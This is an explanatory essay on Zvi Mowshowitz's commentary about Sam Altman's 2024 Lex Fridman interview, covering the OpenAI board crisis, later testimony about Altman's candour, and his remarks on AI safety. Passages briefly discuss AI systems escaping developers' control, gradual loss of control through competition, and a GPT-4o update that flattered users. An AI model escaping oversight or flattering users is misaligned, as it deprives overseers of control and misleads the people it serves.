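# Zvi Mowshowitz's March 2024 Commentary on Sam Altman's Second Lex Fridman Interview

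## The interview, the post and the dispute behind them

On 25 March 2024 the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz published *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman*, his notes on a two-hour interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Mowshowitz covers AI news at great length in his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He also posts copies on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members were arguing about the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT existed. He has long been interested in what people do with words besides describing facts. Three months earlier, on Clearer Thinking's *Simulacra levels, moral mazes, and low-hanging fruit* (2023), he and the host Spencer Greenberg had discussed a scale that runs from statements made because they are true to statements made only for their effect.

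Lex Fridman is a computer scientist who hosts a very popular podcast of long, friendly conversations. He released this interview, episode 419, on 18 March 2024. Altman had been a guest once before, a year earlier, shortly after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model.

OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Mowshowitz took notes because he thought it mattered "where Altman's head is at" as Altman pursues that goal. Two questions recur in the notes, though Mowshowitz doesn't name them. The first is consistency, or whether Altman's statements agree with each other and with what he has done. The second is candour, or whether he says what he believes and doesn't hold back what listeners need in order to judge it. The word "candour" was already loaded because OpenAI's directors had dismissed Altman for a lack of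 it four months before the interview.

### The board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm to raise capital, but the nonprofit's board kept control of both, including the power to dismiss the chief executive. By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

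Reporters at Axios pieced together what happened next in *OpenAI chaos* (2023), and Altman filled in some of it from his side in the interview:

- Friday 17 November. The other four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In the public announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave as the reason that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, the company's main backer, learned of the dismissal about a minute before everyone else. Brockman resigned that evening.
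- Saturday 18 November. Two directors telephoned Altman to ask whether he would discuss coming back, according to his account in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*.
- Sunday 19 November. Talks about his return went on all day. In the evening the board chose a second interim chief executive instead, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. (Axios lists this under the 20th.) Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit.
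- Monday 20 November. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff, eventually 745 of about 770, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said in public that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Tuesday 21 November. Shortly after ten at night OpenAI announced a deal in principle. Altman would return under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

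Altman formally returned as CEO on 29 November. In their messages to staff, published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor announced that Murati would return to her old post and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will", and Taylor promised an independent review of the affair. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at that stage.

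### The WilmerHale review and the former directors' reply

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the review, and in December they hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. On 8 March 2024, ten days before Fridman's episode came out, OpenAI published a summary of a few hundred words and restored Altman to the board.

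According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the old board and Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors and customers. They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning the parties most affected and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not foreseen that dismissing him might destabilize the company. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

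Neither half of that finding amounts to a judgement that Altman had been candid. The two halves are consistent, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when nothing obliges it to. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and reasons, so the directors did act because they thought Altman had not been candid with them. The summary leaves open whether they were right. Amanda Gerut pointed out the same evening, in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust. The company confirmed to Axios that it would release nothing beyond the summary (*Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board*, 2024).

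On a call with journalists that day, Taylor said the review had found that his predecessors acted in good faith, as the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reports. Altman said he was pleased "this whole thing is over" and complained of "people with an agenda" who had leaked to the press. He also apologised for his handling of a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have managed "with more grace and care".

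Toner and McCauley, who had both lost their seats in the settlement, responded on X within hours. They said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Newser's *OpenAI Board* includes the word "thorough", which Axios omitted. They wished the new board well in holding OpenAI to its mission. They cited no incident and accused no one directly, but they were clearly referring to Altman's conduct.

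In May 2024 Toner gave details on a podcast, saying that whenever the board raised a concern, Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation ready. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that after years of this, all four directors concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' version in a reply published in *The Economist* and partly reproduced in the LessWrong post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*. Their argument began with the review, which they had commissioned as their first step as directors. Mowshowitz came to think poorly of that review, and in 2026 he called it "mostly fake" in *OpenAI #16*.

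The dispute reached a courtroom in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the company to trial over its turn towards profit. Jurors heard testimony from Toner and McCauley about the dismissal, CBS News reported, and Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle the dispute over Altman's candour.

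In March 2024 the public had only the summary and the two directors' short reply. When Altman told Fridman that OpenAI was not good at keeping secrets, Mowshowitz remarked that people still didn't know many details of what happened in November 2023, so the company could evidently keep some secrets.

### How the post is made

The post opens with a few short paragraphs that give the verdict, followed by 51 timestamped notes in the order of the recording and one closing paragraph. The first thirteen notes cover the board crisis and its aftermath, which took up a little over the first twenty minutes of the conversation. The rest run from Musk's lawsuit through the video generator Sora, GPT-5, computing power and safety to the question of whether aliens exist.

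The notes vary widely in length. The one on whether OpenAI wants to build a better search engine is ten words long, while the one on Altman's habit of typing without capital letters is a full paragraph of complaint. Twice Mowshowitz writes only "Drink!", as if playing a drinking game based on Fridman's favourite themes. A few notes are pure paraphrase, but most mix paraphrase with comment, often in a single line, and the formatting doesn't distinguish the two.

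The note at 22:45 concerns Fridman's question about whether the crisis had made Altman more hesitant to trust people. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Altman answered "Yes" and described himself as "an extremely trusting person" who had always chosen not to worry about paranoia or edge cases. As a result, he got "a little bit screwed" now and then. He said the crisis had changed how he thought about "default trust of people and planning for the bad scenarios", and that he really didn't like the change.

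In Mowshowitz's one-sentence summary, Altman "instantly says yes", considers himself extremely trusting and unworried by edge cases, and dislikes having to think more about bad scenarios. The summary is fair, but it omits that Altman was talking about trust in people. Mowshowitz then gives his own judgement, starting with "So perhaps this could actually be really good?" He wants AGI in the hands of "someone paranoid about things going horribly wrong", not someone who assumes that things will work out.

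The judgement addresses a different topic from the summary. Altman was describing how he deals with colleagues and directors, while Mowshowitz was describing how a person should approach a dangerous technology. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy noticed this and wrote, "I think you and him are worried about different things." Judging by the transcript, that seems about half right.

The objection is only partly right. Altman did mention planning for bad scenarios, and a moment later Fridman applied the point to AGI, wondering whether a trusting or an untrusting person is better suited to developing it.

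Single quotation marks in the post can enclose a rewording. At 5:15 Mowshowitz has Altman saying that 'his company nearly got destroyed', but Altman's sentence was "My company very nearly got destroyed." The change is harmless. The long remark about AI safety that Mowshowitz puts in double quotation marks in his first note is word for word.

### The verdict, and Fridman as an interviewer

Mowshowitz was "mostly happy" with the interview. He believed that many of Altman's answers were genuine, and he enjoyed the moments when Altman stopped to think about a question. He found no major revelations for people who had followed Altman's earlier appearances, but he saw value in "the sum of little things". His one serious complaint was that Altman had used the phrase "theatrical risk" to dismiss the danger of people losing control of AI.

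This verdict is warmer than many of the individual notes suggest. In the first, Mowshowitz treats a remark of Altman's as a "confession" of having put AI safety at stake to keep power. He also hedges the verdict, saying he learned where Altman's head is, "or at least where he is presenting it as being". His praise for genuine answers is weaker evidence of Altman's candour than it first appears, because a sincere answer can still leave out what matters most.

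Mowshowitz gave Fridman a good share of the credit, for asking harder questions and going into more depth than he had expected. He thinks an interviewer's task is to get the best interviews possible while still getting interviews, and he thought Fridman might be close to the "production possibilities frontier", the economist's term for the point at which more of one good means less of another, in this case tough questions and willing guests. He qualified the praise slightly by adding "given Lex's skill set". In the closing paragraph he says that two hours with Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who prepares heavily for technical interviews, would have been "far more juicy". But Altman is friends with Fridman and was willing to sit down with him.

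A less forgiving commenter on the LessWrong copy thought Altman spoke as though everyone now agreed that the old board had behaved badly, and that Fridman helped him by "asking easy questions" and hardly pushing back. Though the commenter admitted to only skipping through parts of the interview, the transcript supports the complaint, at least on the board crisis. Fridman asked whether the board had too much power and how rigorous its deliberations were, and he raised the criticism of Summers's appointment. But in that opening discussion he never quoted the words "not consistently candid" to Altman or mentioned the WilmerHale review, which was ten days old when the episode appeared.

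Fridman could ask hard questions gently. According to *Sam Altman on GPT-4, ChatGPT, and the Future of AI*, one listener's notes on the first interview, he had Altman make the best case for the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known pessimist about advanced AI. In the second interview, he asked whether Altman trusted himself with the power that AGI would bring. Another LessWrong commenter thought Fridman had "asked all the right questions" and admired his attempts to trip Altman up over Sutskever and Q*, a rumoured OpenAI research project.

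The harshest comment came from a newsletter subscriber, who said Fridman sounded like a "billionaire lapdog" when he asked whether Altman and Musk might be friends again, seconds after bringing up Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The subscriber doubted that Altman would ever come back for a third conversation. Mowshowitz expected that he would, and counted that in Fridman's favour.

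## Altman's account of the board crisis

Fridman began by asking Altman to take him through the board crisis, and Altman described how it had felt. He said the weekend was painful and shameful, but it also brought him many kind messages, which was like reading his own eulogy. While describing this, he said that at times he had thought the affair would be "one of the worst things to ever happen for AI safety". Mowshowitz based the most serious accusation in his post on that remark.

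### The "keep power" argument

The accusation takes up a few lines of the first note. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Altman believed, at least at times, that the crisis might do terrible damage to AI safety.
2. He had a way to end it. If he had come out strongly for Murati as interim chief executive and for a search for an outside successor, that would "presumably" have been fine for safety.
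3. He fought for his job instead.
4. So he was willing to put safety at stake to keep power.

Mowshowitz had argued for the middle steps thirteen days earlier, in *OpenAI: The Board Expands* (2024). He wrote that Altman "had a very real choice to make". Altman could help with the transition, as he had told the directors he would when they dismissed him, and then move on to a new venture with plenty of investors. Or he could fight and risk OpenAI falling apart. Mowshowitz argued that chief executives rarely fight like that, citing the removals at Uber and WeWork and Altman's own exit from the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which he did not fight. Altman also held no equity in OpenAI, so he would have lost no money if it collapsed.

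The argument depends on what Altman was afraid of, and he never said. Fridman moved on to power struggles without asking him. If Altman feared that the fight would tear OpenAI apart, then he did knowingly add to the danger. But perhaps he feared what OpenAI would become without him, or that its researchers would leave for less careful employers. In that case he would have seen going back as the remedy, and the same sentence would support the opposite conclusion.

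The peaceful alternative was also less likely to work than Mowshowitz suggests. *The Board Expands* lists a rival AI company among the ventures Altman might have moved on to. Yet in the note at 12:55, Mowshowitz says the new AGI research effort Altman considered on the Friday would have been quite bad for safety. A graceful exit would therefore have helped only if Altman had then stayed away from AGI. Murati was an unwilling successor who said, in a message to her team that Mowshowitz reprinted, that she had fought the board's actions "aggressively". Still, an endorsement from Altman would have carried great weight with the employees who were threatening to leave on his account, and there is no sign that he offered one.

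### Other explanations

One reader of the LessWrong copy called the argument "kind of horrifying" but could not quite say why. Another gave reasons by listing things Altman might have believed or felt.

Perhaps Altman thought that changing chief executives makes a company lose momentum, and that OpenAI's momentum is good for safety because its competitors care less. Perhaps he doubted that OpenAI would find anyone else who understood the research, managed well and worried about safety as much as he did. Either belief would make fighting seem responsible. Mowshowitz comes close to the second belief. In *The Board Expands* he calls Altman "above replacement" and says he would prefer him to the heads of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral, though he would replace him with Shear if the staff stayed.

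Altman's own reasons are a problem for both explanations. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, he reconsidered on the Saturday because he loved the company and cared about the people at OpenAI, the partners and the shareholders. He didn't mention safety. The answer was unrehearsed, so the omission proves little, but it supports Mowshowitz's suspicion better than the sentence Mowshowitz relied on.

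The commenter also suggested that Altman may have acted out of resentment, because the board had just humiliated him and he would hardly have wanted to help it look good. On this explanation, Altman still risked something he claimed to value, but not out of a calculated love of power. The transcript gives this some support, since Altman mentions "confusion and rage" on the Friday and anger on the Sunday night.

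Another possibility is that Altman's fear was brief and he felt sure of winning by the time he escalated. "There were definitely times" does sound like brief fear, but there is less evidence that he felt confident. He says he expected a deal every few hours until Sunday evening, when the board appointed Shear, and he calls that appointment "the low point of the whole thing". Microsoft's job offer and the staff letter became public only after the appointment.

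Mowshowitz has shown that Altman took a large risk, but not why he took it. "Confession" is too strong a word for a remark with at least two readings. Another of Mowshowitz's notes also counts against calling it a confession. Altman told Fridman that he drifted through the month or so after his return feeling terribly low, and Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Altman "did not see this outcome as such a win".

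The same commenter also complained that Altman talked as if everyone agreed the old board had behaved badly. This complaint is about Altman's candour, and it is more convincing. The commenter said a more scrupulous speaker would have added that some of the directors' worries were reasonable from where they stood, that the WilmerHale review had not settled the question of Altman's character, and that listeners might sensibly keep an eye on him. Altman stressed the old board's inexperience, but the board could still have been right about him.

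Altman came close to admitting mistakes once. He told Fridman that one could say all kinds of things about how far he should have trusted the directors and what he should have done differently, but then he talked about how well he had chosen his team. He discussed the crisis for more than twenty minutes without saying what the directors had accused him of.

### Friday to Sunday

According to Mowshowitz's note at 12:55, Altman says he was ready to move on and "only flipped" to fighting when he heard that the executive team would resist and the board then called him on the Saturday.

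The transcript gives a different account of the executives' role. Altman says he heard on Friday evening that they meant to fight, but went to bed still excited about his new research project ("Onward"). Two directors called the next morning, and even then his immediate reaction was that he didn't want to return. By his account, he changed his mind because the board reopened the question, not because the staff resisted. That matters for the "keep power" argument, because accepting an invitation to negotiate is milder than joining a revolt.

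Mowshowitz said he didn't understand the story Altman was trying to tell. He asked why Altman didn't come back right away while everyone looked for a new board. Altman answers this elsewhere in the interview, saying he didn't think he could work with the old board in the same configuration, so new directors were a condition of his return. Mowshowitz also asked why Altman didn't tell everyone to embrace the leadership of Shear, the successor the board had in place by Sunday night, while they worked things out. Altman says only that the appointment felt really bad and gives no reason for not backing Shear.

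More evidence about the weekend came in April 2026, when The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. People close to Altman questioned in the article whether he could be trusted to lead the company or the technology, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Mowshowitz quoted the article at length and thought it contradicted the story of quiet acceptance. On the day of his dismissal, Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He told the reporters that his phone records show more than twelve hours of calls a day.

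The phrase "government in exile" suggests that Altman expected to return, which fits awkwardly with his account. It doesn't refute that account, because the quoted passage doesn't say when he decided to return, and he had already told Fridman that he spent Friday night talking to people about what came next.

Farrow and Marantz also describe a tense call after Altman's dismissal in which the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, and he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman doesn't recall saying this but doesn't deny it. He told Fridman that the directors phoned to say they hadn't meant to destabilise things, and that for the rest of the weekend he kept hearing that a deal was nearly done. If the reporters' sources are right, he didn't mention that the directors had pressed him about deception, which was what listeners most needed to know about those conversations.

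### Whether the board could fire him

More than an hour later, Fridman asked whether Altman trusted himself with the power that the first builder of AGI would have. Altman didn't answer yes or no, but said that neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or AGI, and that he had never wanted the extra votes that some founders hold. He acknowledged that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He said it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say that the board could just fire him.

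This is one of the more candid moments in the interview, because Altman volunteered a fact that counts against him. He said he could explain "the nuance" of why it was all right to fight the decision after first accepting it, and that most people would agree with him, but he never gave the explanation. In the same answer, he said that no company should be making these decisions and that governments needed to set rules. Fridman thanked him and called the answer powerful.

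Mowshowitz comments mildly on the exchange, noting that Altman defends his conduct and admits that the episode makes his case harder. He is sharper near the start of the post, where Altman says the crisis made OpenAI more resilient. Mowshowitz agrees that this is true from Altman's perspective, "but potentially very much the opposite from other perspectives". The company had, after all, withstood its own board's attempt to replace its chief executive.

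The new board didn't reassure Mowshowitz. In *The Board Expands* he wrote that a board exists to decide whether to fire the chief executive and to choose its own successors. In March 2024 OpenAI added three directors along with Altman: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel; and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. As far as Mowshowitz could tell, none of the three understood AI technically or had ever expressed a view on its dangers. Altman told Fridman a few days later that a board like OpenAI's definitely needs some technical experts. Mowshowitz could find no one on the board, except perhaps D'Angelo, who might check Altman's technical claims.

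Mowshowitz doubted that the WilmerHale review was a serious inquiry, and headed his discussion of it "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real". His main reason was a Washington Post report in which someone the lawyers had interviewed said that WilmerHale offered no way to share information confidentially. Anyone who wanted to accuse Altman would have had to do so without a promise of secrecy, while he was still in charge. Mowshowitz concluded that the people behind the review were "not so interested in finding wrongdoing by Sam Altman". He also quoted Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known on LessWrong, who had heard the same thing and had also heard that the lawyers were looking only at the dismissal itself. In that post Mowshowitz called the inquiry "mostly fake", though he thought it might still have turned up a sufficiently damning document.

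In 2024 that was a strong conclusion to draw from one anonymous source and some hearsay, and OpenAI's summary said the lawyers had examined further issues they came across. The New Yorker investigation gave the doubts more support. As Mowshowitz relays it, Taylor and Summers limited the inquiry to narrow questions of possible crime. Altman told the reporters he believed every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors thought the continuing questions might require another investigation.

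Sutskever, whom the lawyers had interviewed, later testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he had been too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

### What Sutskever saw

By March 2024, "What did Ilya see?" was a running joke online, suggesting that Ilya Sutskever had seen AGI inside OpenAI and been frightened by it. Fridman asked Altman about this, and Altman said that no one at OpenAI had seen AGI. He then praised Sutskever for taking safety concerns very seriously, "broadly speaking", including the effect of AI on society.

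Mowshowitz thought that Altman was choosing his words very carefully, and found a "clear implication" that something Sutskever saw had worried him about safety. Mowshowitz was reading a lot into a compliment. Altman ruled out one explanation and offered no other, and he would naturally praise a colleague he hoped to keep. The inference also fits badly with *The Board Expands*, where Mowshowitz discussed a New York Times report that Sutskever and Murati had each complained to directors about how Altman handled people. He noticed that the report never mentioned AI safety, and recalled his earlier view that the dismissal had not been about safety.

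Sutskever explained himself under oath on 1 October 2025, when lawyers questioned him for Musk's lawsuit. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors at their request. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss him. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he felt would find a way to make the discussions go away. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting for a board whose majority was not "obviously friendly with Sam". (The New Yorker writers count seventy pages of material against Altman and Brockman. Sutskever wrote a separate memo about Brockman, which may account for the difference.)

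Sutskever saw mostly screenshots, and most or all of them came from Murati. He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, saying she had heard it from another executive. He didn't check with that executive or with several others the memo named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said, adding that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

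Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, which is close to what Altman had told Fridman. But at the trial in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed the charge that Altman had lied. He also had no obvious motive to harm the company. He put his remaining stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

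### Where honesty and safety meet

Most of the memo's complaints, as far as the deposition describes them, concern honesty and management. Altman told Sutskever and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. When Dario Amodei, who later co-founded its rival Anthropic, wanted to take over all of research and have Brockman fired, Altman neither agreed nor refused. Such conduct can make employees miserable without making the company's AI more dangerous.

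In one section of the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, thought about the "DSB", an internal body that reviewed new models for safety. The accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had heard this from Murati as well, and admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

Murati appears to describe the same episode in video testimony that the court heard in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026), which relies on The Verge. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". This is stronger evidence than the memo because she was the person Altman was talking to.

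Her testimony also shows that her public support for Altman had been a poor guide to what she thought of him. In March 2024 she wrote to her team that she and Altman had "a strong and productive partnership". Under oath she said that by the autumn of 2023 he had not always been honest with her, and that he had undermined her and set executives against each other. The two accounts are just about compatible. Even in 2024 she acknowledged that she had given directors feedback about Altman when they asked for it.

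A false statement about whether a model needs a safety review is both an honesty issue and a safety issue, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Mowshowitz quotes a New Yorker report of a similar case, in which Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a mandatory safety review. According to the report, Altman left this out of many hours of briefings to the board, and McCauley found out when an employee pulled her aside after a meeting.

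OpenAI's board was supposed to put the mission ahead of the business, and it could do so only if the chief executive told it the truth. Toner testified that the reason for the dismissal was "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). According to Reuters, Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

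Mowshowitz's inference about Sutskever was therefore about half right. Sutskever did come to regard Altman's behaviour as a safety problem, but no one has produced evidence of the single alarming discovery assumed in both the joke and Mowshowitz's note. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that he and Farrow had found many small incidents that added up, but no single piece of conclusive evidence. Altman rejected this whole account when he testified, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

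### Musk's lawsuit

All this testimony came out of a dispute that neither Altman nor Fridman took very seriously in the interview. Mowshowitz writes that both agreed the lawsuit Musk had just filed was legally unserious, though only Fridman actually said so. Altman said he didn't know what it was really about, and remarked that Musk's offer to drop it if OpenAI changed its name showed how seriously Musk meant it. Mowshowitz was sure the suit wasn't about the legal merit of the claims.

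Musk's later federal suit against OpenAI went to a three-week trial in Oakland. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Fortune reports that the time limit for suing was three years. Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so even a ruling on the merits would not necessarily have decided whether Altman had been honest with his board in 2023. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

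## Altman's remarks on loss of control and safety

Right after the exchange about whether the board could fire Altman, Fridman asked him whether he was afraid of losing control of the AGI itself. Loss of control means people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or AI systems collectively. Altman spent about a minute and a half on the subject, and his answer drew the one serious complaint in Mowshowitz's post.

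According to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Altman said that loss of control was "not my top worry as I currently see things", though he had worried about it more at times and might do so again. He agreed that he could be surprised. He called the problem "super hard" and said that OpenAI had great people working on it, but that there were many other things to get right too. When Fridman started to ask how easily an AI could "escape the box", the closed environment in which its developers keep it, and connect to the internet, Altman interrupted to call that "a theatrical risk". He said that a big group of very smart, well-meaning safety researchers had become "super-hung up on this one problem", and that he would argue they had made little progress. He was happy that they worked on it, but he thought it had pushed many other significant risks out of the discussion.

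Mowshowitz called this "quite the rhetorical set of moves" and wrote that it felt "strategically hostile".

### The case against "theatrical risk"

Mowshowitz doesn't explain the charge, but his reasoning is fairly easy to infer. Each of Altman's remarks is mild, and several are generous, but together they suggest that loss of control is a film plot, that the people who worry about it are stuck on it, and that their worrying has a downside. A listener who comes away with that impression will take the researchers less seriously, although Altman has given no reason to think they are wrong. When Fridman asked for his "intuition" for ranking the danger below others, Altman explained why other people overrate it but not why he ranks it lower.

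Altman's defence rests on a definition of "theatrical" risks that he had given half an hour earlier and that Mowshowitz's notes leave out. After Fridman talked about the public's fear of nuclear power, Altman said he worried about a similar reaction to AI. He said that air pollution has killed far more people than nuclear reactors have, but most people would rather live near a coal plant than a reactor. In his view, people give more weight to dangers that would make "a good climax scene of a movie" than to those that do great harm slowly. By this definition, a risk is theatrical because of how people react to it, so it can also be real. Just before giving the definition, Altman had said that he expected some things to go "theatrically wrong" with AI. Mowshowitz records that prediction in his note on the passage and agrees with it.

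So the label doesn't by itself dismiss anything, but the reactor example is a problem. Decades of death counts show that reactors are the smaller danger, even though they are the more frightening one. Nobody has a similar record for AGI. By putting loss of control in the same class as reactors, Altman invites listeners to conclude that it is also smaller than it looks, which is the point in dispute.

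Altman also changed the subject slightly. He called Fridman's picture of an AI breaking out of its box theatrical, and it does sound like a film. But the "one problem" that safety researchers had supposedly got hung up on is much broader. It includes how to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and how to check its work once it is more capable than they are. Very little of this is theatrical. Altman knew the difference, because in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that it need not be the evil machine of science fiction to kill everyone. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

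Mowshowitz partly agreed with Altman about which risks get attention. In his introduction, he wrote that the world underinvests in preventing loss of control from "competitive dynamics that lack bad actors", which he considered far less theatrical than the scenarios people usually discuss. He gave the idea only one sentence. This could happen if a company lets an AI make some of its decisions because the AI is faster and cheaper, and its rivals must then do the same or lose business. Governments and armies face similar pressure. Each step is sensible for whoever takes it, and nobody needs to be malicious or even careless. At some point people can no longer take back control of these decisions, because anyone who tried would fall behind their rivals.

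In Altman's terms, this is a coal plant, a slow danger that people neglect because it isn't dramatic. His own argument about attention should have led him to raise it, but he treated the whole subject as a dramatic risk. "Strategically hostile" fairly describes the second half of his answer, about the researchers, but not the first half, in which he said plainly that the problem was hard, that it needed work and that he might be wrong about how he ranked it.

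The note is a little careless. Mowshowitz reports Altman as saying that "we have to work on it super hard", when Altman had said that the problem was super hard. He also leaves out Altman's remark about the lack of progress, which was Altman's most cutting and the best evidence for the charge.

### Racing, and trusting Musk not to

Altman had in fact talked about competition earlier in the interview. Asked for its pros and cons, he said it brings better products faster and cheaper, but that "if we're not careful" it could feed an arms race, which made him nervous. He admitted to feeling the pressure of that race "in some ways, for sure". He then described four possible futures, depending on whether AGI arrives soon or late and whether the "takeoff" from there to far more capable systems is slow or fast. He thought it would be safest if AGI arrived soon and the takeoff was slow.

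Mowshowitz only records this preference, using "although" to mark the tension between the two wishes. The usual argument for combining them, which OpenAI had made in a 2023 statement of its plans, is that if AGI comes early, there will be fewer chips to run it on, so the takeoff will be slower. If it comes late, the world will have spent years accumulating chips, and whoever builds it can immediately run it on an enormous scale. This argument is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with what Altman had told Fridman five minutes earlier, that the world should invest heavily in making a lot more computing power.

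Fridman brought up Musk, who had founded a rival company, xAI, and was suing Altman. Altman said he assumed that Musk was "not going to race unsafely". Mowshowitz thought Altman had said this for effect, calling it "a sentence not selected for its predictive accuracy", and advised readers to consider Musk's track record. The transcript supports this reading more than Mowshowitz's own note does, in which Altman says that Musk cares about safety. Altman actually said "Elon says, at least, that he cares a great deal", and when Fridman suggested that collaboration would help everybody, Altman replied that this was "Not really the thing he's most known for." Altman was holding Musk to his public statements, and probably enjoyed doing so.

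Mowshowitz wanted anyone building AGI to be much less trusting than this, so he welcomed the effect of the board crisis on Altman, writing, "Legitimately sorry, Altman, gotta take one for the team on this one." Altman went on to tell Fridman that he was the "extreme opposite of a cynical person", which was not a point in his favor by Mowshowitz's standard.

### Written rules and the Model Spec

Mowshowitz responds more warmly to Altman's suggestion about model behavior than to anything else he said about safety. A few weeks before the interview, Google's Gemini had embarrassed the company by generating pictures of Black Nazis. Altman said it would be nice to write down what a model is supposed to do, publish it, take public input and explain the edge cases. If the model then did something objectionable, people could tell whether it was a bug for the company to fix or a policy for them to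 argue about. When Fridman worried that such documents tend to be vague, Altman agreed that vague ones don't work and said a company should have to state the principle and then "what it should say in that case".

Altman asked for both principles and specific rules. Mowshowitz wrote "Bravo" and added that writing the rules down makes a company more blameworthy, but he summarised the idea as "Not principles, specific rules".

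OpenAI published a first draft of such a document, the Model Spec, on 8 May 2024, seven weeks after the episode came out. It has general objectives, some firm rules and a larger set of default behaviours, many illustrated with a sample request and a better and a worse reply. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The preferred reply gives the scientific consensus and then declines to keep arguing, while the rejected one keeps trying to persuade the user. Many people would choose the rejected reply, but they can now object to a decision that OpenAI has acknowledged, which is the kind of debate Altman had wanted. Mowshowitz reviewed the draft that June and welcomed it for much the same reason, that outsiders can see whether OpenAI intended a response.

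The distinction between bugs and policies helped in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users absurdly. The Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI treated the flattery as a failure and withdrew the update within days. This is the clearest case of Altman doing what he told Fridman he would like to do. Publishing a standard for a model is also the least demanding of his safety ideas, because it takes no computing power away from products and delays no release.

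### "The whole company"

Fridman also asked about the process for keeping a model from doing dangerous things. Altman answered that safety, broadly defined, would at some point be "mostly what we think about, the whole company". He mentioned theft by state actors, technical alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend) and the effects on society and the economy. "It's not like you have one safety team," he said. Mowshowitz wrote in his paraphrase that safety would become the company's main concern "soon", which Altman did not say. Mowshowitz noticed the lack of specifics but excused it because Fridman hadn't asked for any.

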